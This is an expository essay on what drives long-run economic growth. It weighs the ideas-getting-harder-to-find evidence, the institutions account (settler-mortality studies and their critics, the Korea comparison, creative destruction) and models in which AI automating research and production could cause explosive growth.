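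The complaint about inconsistency is fair, and the inconsistency makes the medical results hard to compare with the others. The larger objection matters less for growth theory. Economists want to know whether a fixed number of researchers can keep living standards growing by a fixed percentage, so percentages are the right unit. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their result is much less secure as a claim about how hard it is to think of something new.

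Working mainly with data on American farming, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, agree that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth. They dispute that this shows a fall in research productivity. They object that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with research in the same period, when research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually loses its value. A wheat variety, for example, may take a decade to breed and then lose its resistance to disease.

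Newer studies of American firms suggest that something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. This does not seem to be because firms are patenting smaller ideas, since the link between a firm's patents and the growth of its labour productivity stayed fairly steady. The growth that fell was unconnected with patents.

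Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) includes the abstract of a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The study found that the returns to research rose sharply, but that innovations also became obsolete faster as rivals replaced them. Both can happen while the whole economy stagnates, because part of one firm's gain from an innovation is another's loss. These results weaken the claim that easy discoveries are running out, but the United States still does far more research than it used to and grows no faster.

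A β of about 3 also makes the accelerating population growth that Kremer documented harder to explain. If Jones's equation replaces Kremer's original one, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(1 − (1−α)β). With β at 3 and land's share, 1−α, at one-third, the exponent is zero, and population grows at a steady rate instead of speeding up. Kremer's estimates put the exponent at around 1 or above, which leaves almost no room for ideas to get harder to find. He suggests that land's effective share may be only a tenth once capital is included, which would raise the exponent to 0.7. Perhaps people also became more inventive as they crowded into cities, or ideas became harder to find only recently. The long-run and modern data still imply very different values of β.

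### Where American growth came from

Population growth is the only lasting source of growth in Jones's theory, but he finds it explains little of recent American growth. Of the roughly 2% annual growth since 1950, he attributes 0.5 points to education, since average schooling rose by nearly a year per decade, and 0.2 points to a larger share of people having jobs. Capital grew in step with output, so it adds nothing in his version of growth accounting. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

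He assigns 0.3 of the 1.3 points to better allocation, mainly because less discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the work they were best at. The remaining point comes from new ideas. If γ is one-third and the labour force grows by 1% a year, that growth accounts for about 0.3 points. The other 0.7 points come from a rise in research intensity, the share of people who do research.

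Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumed the value of γ, and the figure for allocation is a guess based on mixed evidence. If γ were two-thirds, population growth would account for about 0.7 points and research intensity for 0.3. With either value, most of the growth came from changes that can't go on forever. The share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, and years of schooling have already levelled off among younger Americans. Once these changes end, growth would be 0.3% a year on his central figures. Incomes would then take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%.

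The number of researchers is already growing more slowly. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though some Chinese research goes into catching up.

Birth rates are a bigger problem for the theory. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and high-income countries averaged 1.7 in 2015–2020. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stop rising, which he calls the empty planet scenario. If β is 3, technology is now growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, technology would never quite double from its present level.

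The world could have many more researchers without a larger population. Fewer than 10 million people, or one or two in every thousand, do research full-time. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over a century. If China, India and other countries trained enough people to multiply the number of researchers by seven, incomes would eventually be about 1.9 times as high as they would otherwise be. This would still be a one-time gain, because once every talented person had the chance to do research, growth would again depend on births, unless machines could do research too.

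## The institutions account: growth as the result of rules and beliefs

Defenders of the institutions account argue that coal, machines and ideas go unused wherever people cannot keep, trade or act on what they make. For example, a talented woman cannot add to the stock of ideas if no laboratory will hire her, and a good invention does not raise output if nobody dares to invest in it. In 1973 the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas wrote that innovation, education and the accumulation of capital "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson start from this claim in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005). They treat innovation, education and capital accumulation as only proximate causes of growth, and institutions as the deeper cause behind them.

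North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", and won a Nobel Prize in 1993 for his work on them. Property rights are the most important of these rules for growth, since a farmer who expects a tax collector to seize any extra grain won't dig an irrigation ditch, even if she knows how.

### Why rulers keep bad rules

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson call institutions extractive when they let a small group take wealth from everyone else. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson contrast these with inclusive institutions, which protect most people's property, let them enter any trade and limit what rulers can do.

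Acemoglu and colleagues think bad institutions last because of what economists call a commitment problem, in which a ruler and his subjects would both gain from a deal but neither can be held to it. Suppose a king takes 50 from an economy that produces 100. If he accepted inclusive institutions and gave up the power to seize property, output might double to 200, and his subjects could pay him 60 and still be much better off. But he would then have no way to make them keep paying. If he keeps his power and only promises not to use it, they can't hold him to the promise, so they don't invest, and he continues to take 50 out of 100.

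Whether institutions change depends on who has power. After the Black Death, workers were scarce all over Europe. In the west, peasants used this to bargain for their freedom, and serfdom had largely gone by the early sixteenth century. In Poland and East Prussia, landlords instead made serfs of peasants who had been among the freest in Europe. The historian Robert Brenner attributes the difference partly to western villagers' greater practice in organising against their lords. The rise in English incomes after the plague was therefore not an automatic result of the smaller population.

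### The settler-mortality study

Hartley writes in *Reconsidering Why Some Nations Fail — and Others Prosper* that institutional economics was mostly theoretical until around 2000. Economists knew that countries with secure property were richer, but this could be because rich countries can afford better courts, or because a third factor such as climate affects both. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for an instrument, meaning something that had shaped institutions and could affect present-day incomes only through them. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies.

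They reasoned that where Europeans could survive, as in Australia and Canada, many settled and demanded the rights they had at home. Where disease killed them, few settled, and the colonial power set up an extractive state. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60% of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. New rulers often kept these institutions after independence. Governments knew the death rates. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, who went to Australia instead.

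The instrument is invalid if the same diseases make countries poor today. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the main killers, malaria and yellow fever, did much less harm to adults who had grown up with them. Indian soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 11 to 13 per thousand a year, and British soldiers there at 70 to 170.

The study covers 64 former colonies and measures institutions with an index, from 0 to 10, of how well governments protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. Acemoglu and colleagues first predicted each country's score from settler mortality, which accounted for 27% of the variation in scores. They then compared the predicted scores with incomes in 1995 and estimated that one extra point raises the logarithm of income by 0.94 (standard error 0.16), which multiplies income by about 2.6.

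| Version of the estimate | Effect on log income (standard error) | One point multiplies income by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation, no instrument | 0.52 (0.06) | 1.7 |
| With the instrument, all 64 countries | 0.94 (0.16) | 2.6 |
| Without the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.28 (0.36) | 3.6 |
| Without Africa | 0.58 (0.10) | 1.8 |
| Allowing for malaria today | 0.69 (0.25) | 2.0 |

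On the main estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold; Chile was in fact more than eleven times as rich. Acemoglu and colleagues call sevenfold an upper bound, because part of the gap between the two countries' scores for institutions may be measurement error. Once they allowed for institutions, African and tropical countries were no poorer than others. Their working paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2000), attributed about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies to institutions. But the estimated effect of institutions is much smaller without the African countries, and it is not statistically significant among African countries alone.

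Albouy (2012), a published comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, criticized that paper's mortality data. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues gave the other 36 a rate from a place they thought similar. Angola and Uganda, for example, have the rate of French soldiers in western Mali. Mali's own rate is 2,940 deaths per thousand soldiers a year, which can exceed 1,000 because it assumes that a new soldier replaces each one who dies. Yellow fever killed 49% of one force in two months of 1878, and Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied that by six to get the annual rate. The rates for 16 Latin American countries come from 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the rate for French soldiers in Mexico.

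Albouy also found that the data mix soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and so caught more diseases. The countries with campaign rates tend to be poorer, which strengthens the apparent link between mortality and institutions. When he dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for campaigns, that link virtually disappeared. The confidence interval for the effect of institutions on income was then often infinite, so the data put no limit on how large the effect might be.

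Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that the highest death rates were a problem, so they capped every rate at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century authority had given as the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, their results held even in the 28 countries that Albouy kept. They called dropping almost 60% of the sample arbitrary, and argued that soldiers did much the same things on campaign as at other times. They also found that Albouy's results without the cap depended largely on one unusual country, the Gambia.

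The cap is sensible, since an epidemic that kills half a force in two months is a poor guide to mortality in an ordinary year. Settler mortality and institutions are probably related, but an estimate that depends on how researchers treat a few West African epidemics can't be as precise as 0.94 suggests. The dispute resumed when the three economists won the 2024 Nobel economics prize for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reported economists' concern that the data would fit other theories just as well.

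### Schooling, Korea and democracy

Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that settlers brought their education with them, and that human capital is a more basic cause of growth than institutions. If so, settler mortality is not a valid instrument even if the death rates are accurate, because it affects income through schooling as well as through institutions. They also objected that the expropriation index measures how rulers behave rather than the limits on their power, so a dictator who chooses to respect property scores well. In their view, poor countries often grow and educate their people under such dictators, then improve their political institutions later.

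Acemoglu and colleagues had already controlled for the share of the population with European ancestors, which left their estimate almost unchanged at 0.96. That makes it less likely that some other advantage of European settlement explains the result, but ancestry is a poor measure of schooling. Education and good government arrived together in the settler colonies, so their effects are very hard to separate.

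Korea comes closer to an experiment. Until 1945 it was one country with one language and culture, and a similar climate throughout. The north had more heavy industry. The Japanese conglomerate Noguchi, which accounted for a third of Japan's investment in Korea, centred its operations there. Maddison estimated that incomes in the two halves were about equal when they separated. The north abolished private ownership of land and capital, and the south kept it. By 2000, income per person was $16,100 in the south and $1,000 in the north.

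Differences in schooling or geography before 1945 can't easily explain a gap that large. But South Korea's fastest growth began under Park Chung Hee, who took power in 1961 and ruled as a dictator. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for private property and markets but provides little evidence about democracy. Glaeser and colleagues use the comparison to support their own view.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, directly tests the effect of political institutions on growth, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during economic crises, so an ordinary recovery could look like an effect of democracy. The economists therefore compared countries with similar recent income histories, and also used waves of democratisation among neighbouring countries as an instrument. They found that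 becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, a large effect for a political reform but small beside the fourteenfold rise in world incomes since 1820. China has grown very fast since 1978 under one-party rule. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that an extractive state can grow for decades by copying foreign technology, but that its growth will fade as it approaches the technological frontier, where it would have to let newcomers displace powerful firms.

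### Creative destruction

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter called this displacement creative destruction, and in 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned it into a mathematical theory of growth. In their model, each innovation is a better version of an existing product, and the firm that makes it dominates the market until another firm improves on it. Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, describes the result as turbulence among firms together with steady growth overall. If innovations in each product arrive at an average rate of z a year and each raises productivity by a fraction s, then

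average growth rate = z · ln(1 + s)

If a new version arrives every five years on average and is 10% better, growth is 0.2 × ln(1.1), or about 1.9% a year.

The same rate z determines how much an innovation is worth to the firm that makes it. If the innovation earns a profit of π a year and the interest rate is r, its value is

V = π / (r + z)

because each year there is a chance z that a rival will end the profits. With a profit of $1 million a year, an interest rate of 5% and z at 20%, the innovation is worth $4 million. If the firm could keep rivals out for good, the same profit would be worth $20 million. It would therefore pay the firm to spend up to $16 million on lobbying, lawsuits or bribes to stop the next innovator.

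Romer concluded that firms do too little research, but in Aghion and Howitt's model they can also do too much, because some research mainly takes customers from a rival. Later work in this tradition predicts that innovation is highest when competition is moderate, because firms with too little competition have no rivals to escape and firms with too much earn too little from innovating. Galor reports that studies of firms and industries broadly fit this pattern.

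Incumbents can block newcomers only if the law or the government helps them. Around 1910 the United States had roughly 25,000 banks. Mexico had 42, and two of them held 60% of bank assets, because the government had given monopolies to insiders. American states had also protected bank monopolies at first and shared their profits, but then had to compete with each other for people and investment.

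Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a powerful group resists change most when it threatens the group's power as well as its income. English landowners did nothing to stop the sharp fall in rents after 1870, because they still had the political power to benefit from a more efficient economy. Caribbean plantation owners, whose power depended on the plantation system, kept that system even when industry and commerce promised more growth.

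### Useful knowledge and respect for commerce

The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for his work on why innovation became continuous, and Aghion and Howitt shared the other half. Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, of how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, of how to do something. Craftsmen had made inventions for thousands of years, but progress usually stalled because nobody knew why the inventions worked.

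The fight against tropical disease is an example. Europeans knew that quinine, from the bark of a South American tree, protected people from malaria. But most doctors thought that bad air from swamps caused the disease, and few people took quinine regularly. In the 1880s, during the French attempt to dig the Panama Canal, hospital staff stood the legs of beds in pots of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the pots. Europeans began to control both diseases only late in the century, after scientists had worked out what mosquitoes did.

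Mokyr argues that during the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, western Europeans joined the two kinds of knowledge, theory and craft. Scholars measured and experimented, and shared their results through letters and societies. Instrument makers and mechanics used the results to build machines, which raised new questions for the scholars. This feedback depended on institutions that stopped established trades from suppressing new methods. The economist Andrew Steer, whom Letzing quotes in *What drives economic growth?* (2025), summarises Mokyr's main point as the need for "a culture that welcomes disruptive change".

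Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, gives beliefs an even larger role. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) she argues that the decisive change was in how people talked about commerce. In the Netherlands and then in England, people who had looked down on merchants and inventors began to respect them, so more people tried new things. She thinks property rights can't explain the timing, because English property had been reasonably secure for centuries before incomes took off.

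This is a serious objection to explaining growth by property rights alone, and it also weakens the evidence from the colonies. Comparisons between countries can show why Chile is richer than Nigeria without explaining why the whole world was poor until 1820. But beliefs are harder to measure than laws, and causation may run the other way, with people respecting merchants who have already made their town rich. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinism encouraged hard work and saving. The best test of Mokyr's and McCloskey's theories is how well they fit the details of Britain's industrial revolution.

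Galor thinks Aghion, Howitt and Mokyr explain growth well in countries at the technological frontier but do not explain how countries escaped stagnation. In his view, incomes could rise permanently only when parents had fewer children and educated them more, and poor countries still depend more on this change than on invention.

### AI and slow-changing organisations

If the institutions account is right, even a very capable technology will raise output slowly where rules and organisations stay the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this argument about artificial intelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical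 trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. To shorten that delay, they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently.

Some of the caution is justified. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss software that the medical records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Other delays look more like incumbents protecting themselves. For example, Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI, which also protect lawyers' fees.

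Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) cites scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4% to 15.4% a year. On the institutions account, the lower figures are more likely unless governments and firms reorganise. New firms could speed up this change, but only where the law lets them compete. A start-up can build its work around AI from the beginning, while an old hospital or bank has to change its habits and contracts.

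Economists will be able to test whether institutions determine how quickly economies gain from AI, because people in many countries can use the same models. If institutions do, gains should be larger in countries and industries that change their rules. If gains are small everywhere, a more likely explanation is that some necessary tasks are still slow however people organise them.

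## The intelligence account: growth when machines can do research

Better rules can bring more people into laboratories and let them use what they discover, but the supply of people is still limited. Defenders of the intelligence account think machines could remove that limit. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted by the philosopher Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*).

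The economic version of the argument requires less than Good's, because machine researchers only have to be cheap and numerous, not cleverer than human ones. Thinking produces technology, and thinkers have always been scarce because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Once a program can do a chemist's work, any computer with enough capacity can run another copy.

Virtual researchers could be numerous quite soon. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. Jones (2026), in *A.I.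 and Our Economic Future*, describes AI as part of a century of automation, but says one can argue that automating intelligence has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

### The broken loop

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms reinvest part of what they earn. People were accumulable too until the demographic transition, which broke the feedback loop between people, ideas and output.

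If a company sold robots that could do any job more cheaply than a person, firms could spend their profits on more robots. More output could then lead to more labour again, and growth should start speeding up as it did before.

This assumes that falling birth rates ended the acceleration. It may instead have ended because ideas got harder to find. Davidson considered this and concluded from several models that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output. That conclusion depends on land's share of income. In the Malthusian model, with β at 3 and land earning a third of income, population grows at a steady rate. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If the same equation described machines, with a resource share of 5%, doubling the number of machines would raise their growth rate by about 80%. Machines could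 therefore restart the acceleration even if farming populations were never enough to drive it alone.

Davidson also thinks the steady growth of the last 150 years is hard to explain. In most theories, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Jones's theory, for instance, requires population to keep growing at a constant rate, which demographers don't expect. Davidson concludes that the steady period may be a transition to either stagnation or explosive growth, meaning GWP growth of more than 30% a year.

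In 2021 he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Together these give a more than 10% chance of explosive growth from AI. Growth experts in a survey he cites expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But they saw data only from 1900 onwards, and the survey didn't mention AI.

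### When machines replace workers

Machines could speed up growth even if people still did all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks. People do some tasks and machines do the rest, so capital's exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do. Output per person grows at the rate of technology, g, plus α times the growth of capital per person. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

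growth rate of output per person = g / (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do a third of the tasks, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If they do two-thirds, it grows by 3%.

This prediction does not fit the historical record. Machines have been taking over tasks for two hundred years, yet growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly steady through most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones, or the tasks not yet automated may hold back the rest.

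Neither explanation would apply if machines could do everything. Trammell and Korinek write output in that case as

Y = A · K + B · L

where A is the number of new machines that a machine can build in a year. If each machine can build half a machine a year and owners reinvest 60% of output, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear. Growth would be explosive without a single new idea. If A also improves, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages may rise or fall.

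Land and other natural resources slow this down. If they earn 5% of income, and machines and workers earn the rest, full automation raises α to 0.95, and technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. That is more than ten times the rate when α is one-third, but still below the 30% threshold.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that this kind of economy could arrive without any sudden advance in AI. Suppose a robot that can do any job has a fixed but very high price. As long as technology keeps raising wages, the robot will eventually be cheaper than a worker. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay the change but might not prevent it.

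### When machines do the research

Now suppose machines do all the research, but people are still needed in production. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is R^λ / A^β. Capital replaces researchers, so R grows with the capital stock, which grows with output, and output is roughly proportional to A times the number of workers, L. Substituting gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β) · L^λ

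Better technology now funds more research, which raises growth, but growth keeps accelerating only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 1, β at 3 and population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth in output per person rises only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The effect in the meantime could still be large. If the computing capacity available for research kept doubling every ten months for five years, research effort would rise 64-fold. With β at 3, technology would eventually be four times as good as it would otherwise have been. This would be a one-time gain unless better technology also helped machines take over production.

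When machines work in both, each kind of automation strengthens the other. More output pays for more machines, the machines do more research, and better technology raises output again. Trammell and Korinek show that growth is then hyperbolic if

1 / (1 − α) > β

when machines do all the research and λ is 1. With β at 3, α has to exceed two-thirds, about twice capital's share of income today. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach almost the same figure, 0.68, from the estimates by Bloom and colleagues. Machines would have to do most of the work in production, but people could keep a good part of it.

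Returns to adding AI researchers might also diminish more slowly than returns to adding human ones. A firm that doubles its computing capacity can run one larger system instead of two separate ones, while human brains can't be combined. The firm can also copy its best system, whereas a country that doubles its research staff has to hire less talented people. One study that Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that without this fall in average ability, λ/β would be about three-fifths instead of one-third. But automated researchers may still need information that only real production provides, such as how a new alloy behaves after years in an engine.

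Creative destruction could also slow growth, because an innovation is worth less when rivals replace it sooner. If AI raised the replacement rate in the earlier example from 20% to 100% a year, the innovation's value would fall from $4 million to about $950,000. Firms would then spend less on each innovation. Aghion and colleagues show that AI that automates only some steps of research could even reduce growth, because people would have less reason to do the remaining steps.

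### The condition for an explosion

β averages 3 but differs widely between fields, and AI firms do their research in the fields where progress has come most easily. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. They set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for computer hardware and 3.1 for research in general. They define explosive growth as growth that keeps speeding up, whatever its rate, and find that it happens when two feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In the technological loop, better chips and software help researchers improve chips and software, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

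In a simplified version, effective compute is the total amount of work that AI systems can do, which equals software efficiency times chip quality times spending on chips. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the tasks in each field, and tasks combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Then 1 percent more effective compute raises research effort by f percent. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, this eventually improves technology by f/β percent.

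The gain is f% for software and (f/0.2)%, or 5f%, for hardware, because chip research has run into diminishing returns so slowly. For general research it is only (f/3.1)%, which raises output by about 0.5f% once capital has caught up. If machines also do a fraction f of the tasks in producing goods, output rises by another f%. The extra output pays for more chips.

Growth keeps speeding up if these gains total more than 1%, because each round of improvement is then larger than the last. The sums give the same thresholds as the full model.

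| Where machines take over tasks | Gain from 1% more effective compute | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f% | about 17% |
| All research and production | about 7.5f% | about 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because β for hardware is only 0.2. If it were 0.4, the threshold for hardware alone would double to 40%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 20%. Better chip designs also can't raise effective compute until factories make the new chips.

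Fully automating software research gives a gain of exactly 1%, which is on the borderline, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to pass it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate their model to recent trends in AI progress and assume that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified version of the model, the gains add up to about 1.3%. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output, within six years.

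No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date only marks when the model must have stopped working. The six-year figure also depends on fully automating software research, which the simulation assumes rather than predicts. The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters too, because if tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks limit output and a fixed amount of automation eventually stops helping. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case, but only if machines keep taking over new tasks fast enough.

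The estimate for software is the least certain, and it matters most for an explosion that starts inside AI companies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. In the simplest case r is 1/β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. They cite a central estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates for particular kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

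Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give a 50% chance that the software loop alone would make AI progress accelerate, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for chip production by robots. They call their work a rough research note, and their figures leave out regulation and other human delays. The range for r is wide, so confident forecasts in either direction are hard to justify. If r is 0.4, each doubling of software would take more than twice as much extra effort as the model above assumes, and the loop would fade out unless hardware or the wider economy kept it going.

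### Adding the cost of investment

Even if the condition for an explosion is met, firms would need time to build the necessary chips and factories. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, treats the pace of building as an investment problem. In the first part of the model, spending on chips, data centres and research produces effective compute. In the second, effective compute automates tasks. Compute used for training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and compute used to run the trained systems raises the number of digital workers doing them. In the third, people, machines and natural resources produce output, some of which pays for more compute.

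In the model, a planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest to give people the most consumption over time. Expanding quickly brings extra costs, called adjustment costs. For example, a firm that wants ten chip factories next year has to pay more for each one than a firm that builds one a year. The model also allows for physical limits on how efficient hardware can become.

*GATE* is more cautious than the 2026 model in some ways. It omits one of the loops, productivity growth from research outside AI. This may not matter much, since general research adds only about 0.5f of the 7.5f in the simplified calculation. But the planner is more farsighted than any real government or market, and would invest heavily before the benefits arrived. Users can reduce this investment by making the planner less certain about future automation or by making it ignore some of the benefits of research.

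Some of *GATE*'s simplifications could make automation look too easy or too hard. It has no separate role for data, treats physical and mental tasks alike, and doesn't let people invent new tasks. In the model, displaced workers either all move to the remaining jobs or leave work for good. The model is therefore most useful for comparing assumptions, and the six-year simulation would be more informative if it were rerun with adjustment costs.

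### The objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately defended. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are warier and deeper. He argues that because "fishing-out is a feature of problems, not agents", machine researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones.

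Thorstad is right about that, but Davidson's equations already include it. Whether growth speeds up depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips, an estimate that defenders of the loop rely on too. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Chips became harder to improve, but slowly enough that an 18-fold increase in research effort kept up the pace, which is why β for hardware is only about 0.2.

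This may not continue. Thorstad points out that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across and each new factory costs billions of dollars. β could rise sharply near a physical limit, in which case estimates based on past data would overstate the strength of the loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower their estimate for chips partly for this reason, though they still expect it to stay well above the threshold.

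His best argument is that more computing power may not yield much more intelligence. Exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. If the same is true of research ability, a thousand times as much compute would produce only slightly better researchers. The chess result depends partly on the rating scale, which is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the same opponent's by ten. The economic argument also doesn't need each researcher to get much cleverer, because it can rely on more copies of the same researcher, provided the copies find different things to work on.

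Thorstad is more persuasive against the philosophers who have defended an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person, he said, made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that Turing's advantage as a designer was probably not modest, and that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Such a case can't show that progress will stay easy through many rounds of improvement.

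He adds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Davidson answers a similar objection by noting that growth has reached unprecedented rates before. That is a good reason not to treat past growth rates as a limit, but the last tenfold increase in growth rates took about five hundred years, and Davidson is considering another within this century.

Thorstad mainly disputes claims about how intelligent machines will become. He doesn't argue against weaker claims about the economy, which he thinks deserve serious consideration. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since AI systems might never become a thousand times more intelligent than people, but billions of ordinary ones could still raise growth above 30% a year.

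### Limits outside the models

Even a strong loop might face obstacles that the equations leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and three in favour. One of the three doesn't require new ideas. In their model, firms use savings to build digital workers and the machines those workers use. If society saves 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country, digital workers multiply fast enough for 30% growth as long as each one costs less than about $15,000.

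Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000 with 2023 hardware, assuming software matches the brain's efficiency. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher, as some estimates suggest, the worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produced. Cheaper hardware would help. Prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate would fall tenfold in about eight years. Robots for physical work would add to the cost.

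A larger problem is whether people would want everything the digital workers could produce. Twice as many people could eat twice as much food and live in twice as many houses, but if only the number of machines doubled, the same people would have to want twice as much, and a second identical refrigerator is worth little. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the standard of living of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times over without new technology. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but people would probably need new kinds of goods to keep wanting more for decades.

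They judge five of the nine objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI and mistakes in the statistics. They consider the other four very unlikely to do so. On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took people, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. AI is easier to restrict while it needs huge data centres than it will be once better software lets it run on less hardware. The British ban is an imperfect comparison, because other governments wanted the machines, whereas several governments today might want to slow AI for the same reasons.

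Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land and energy would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that growth would take less than eighteen years. Resource limits might therefore not prevent explosive growth, but they would probably keep it short unless people learned to produce much more from the same land and energy.

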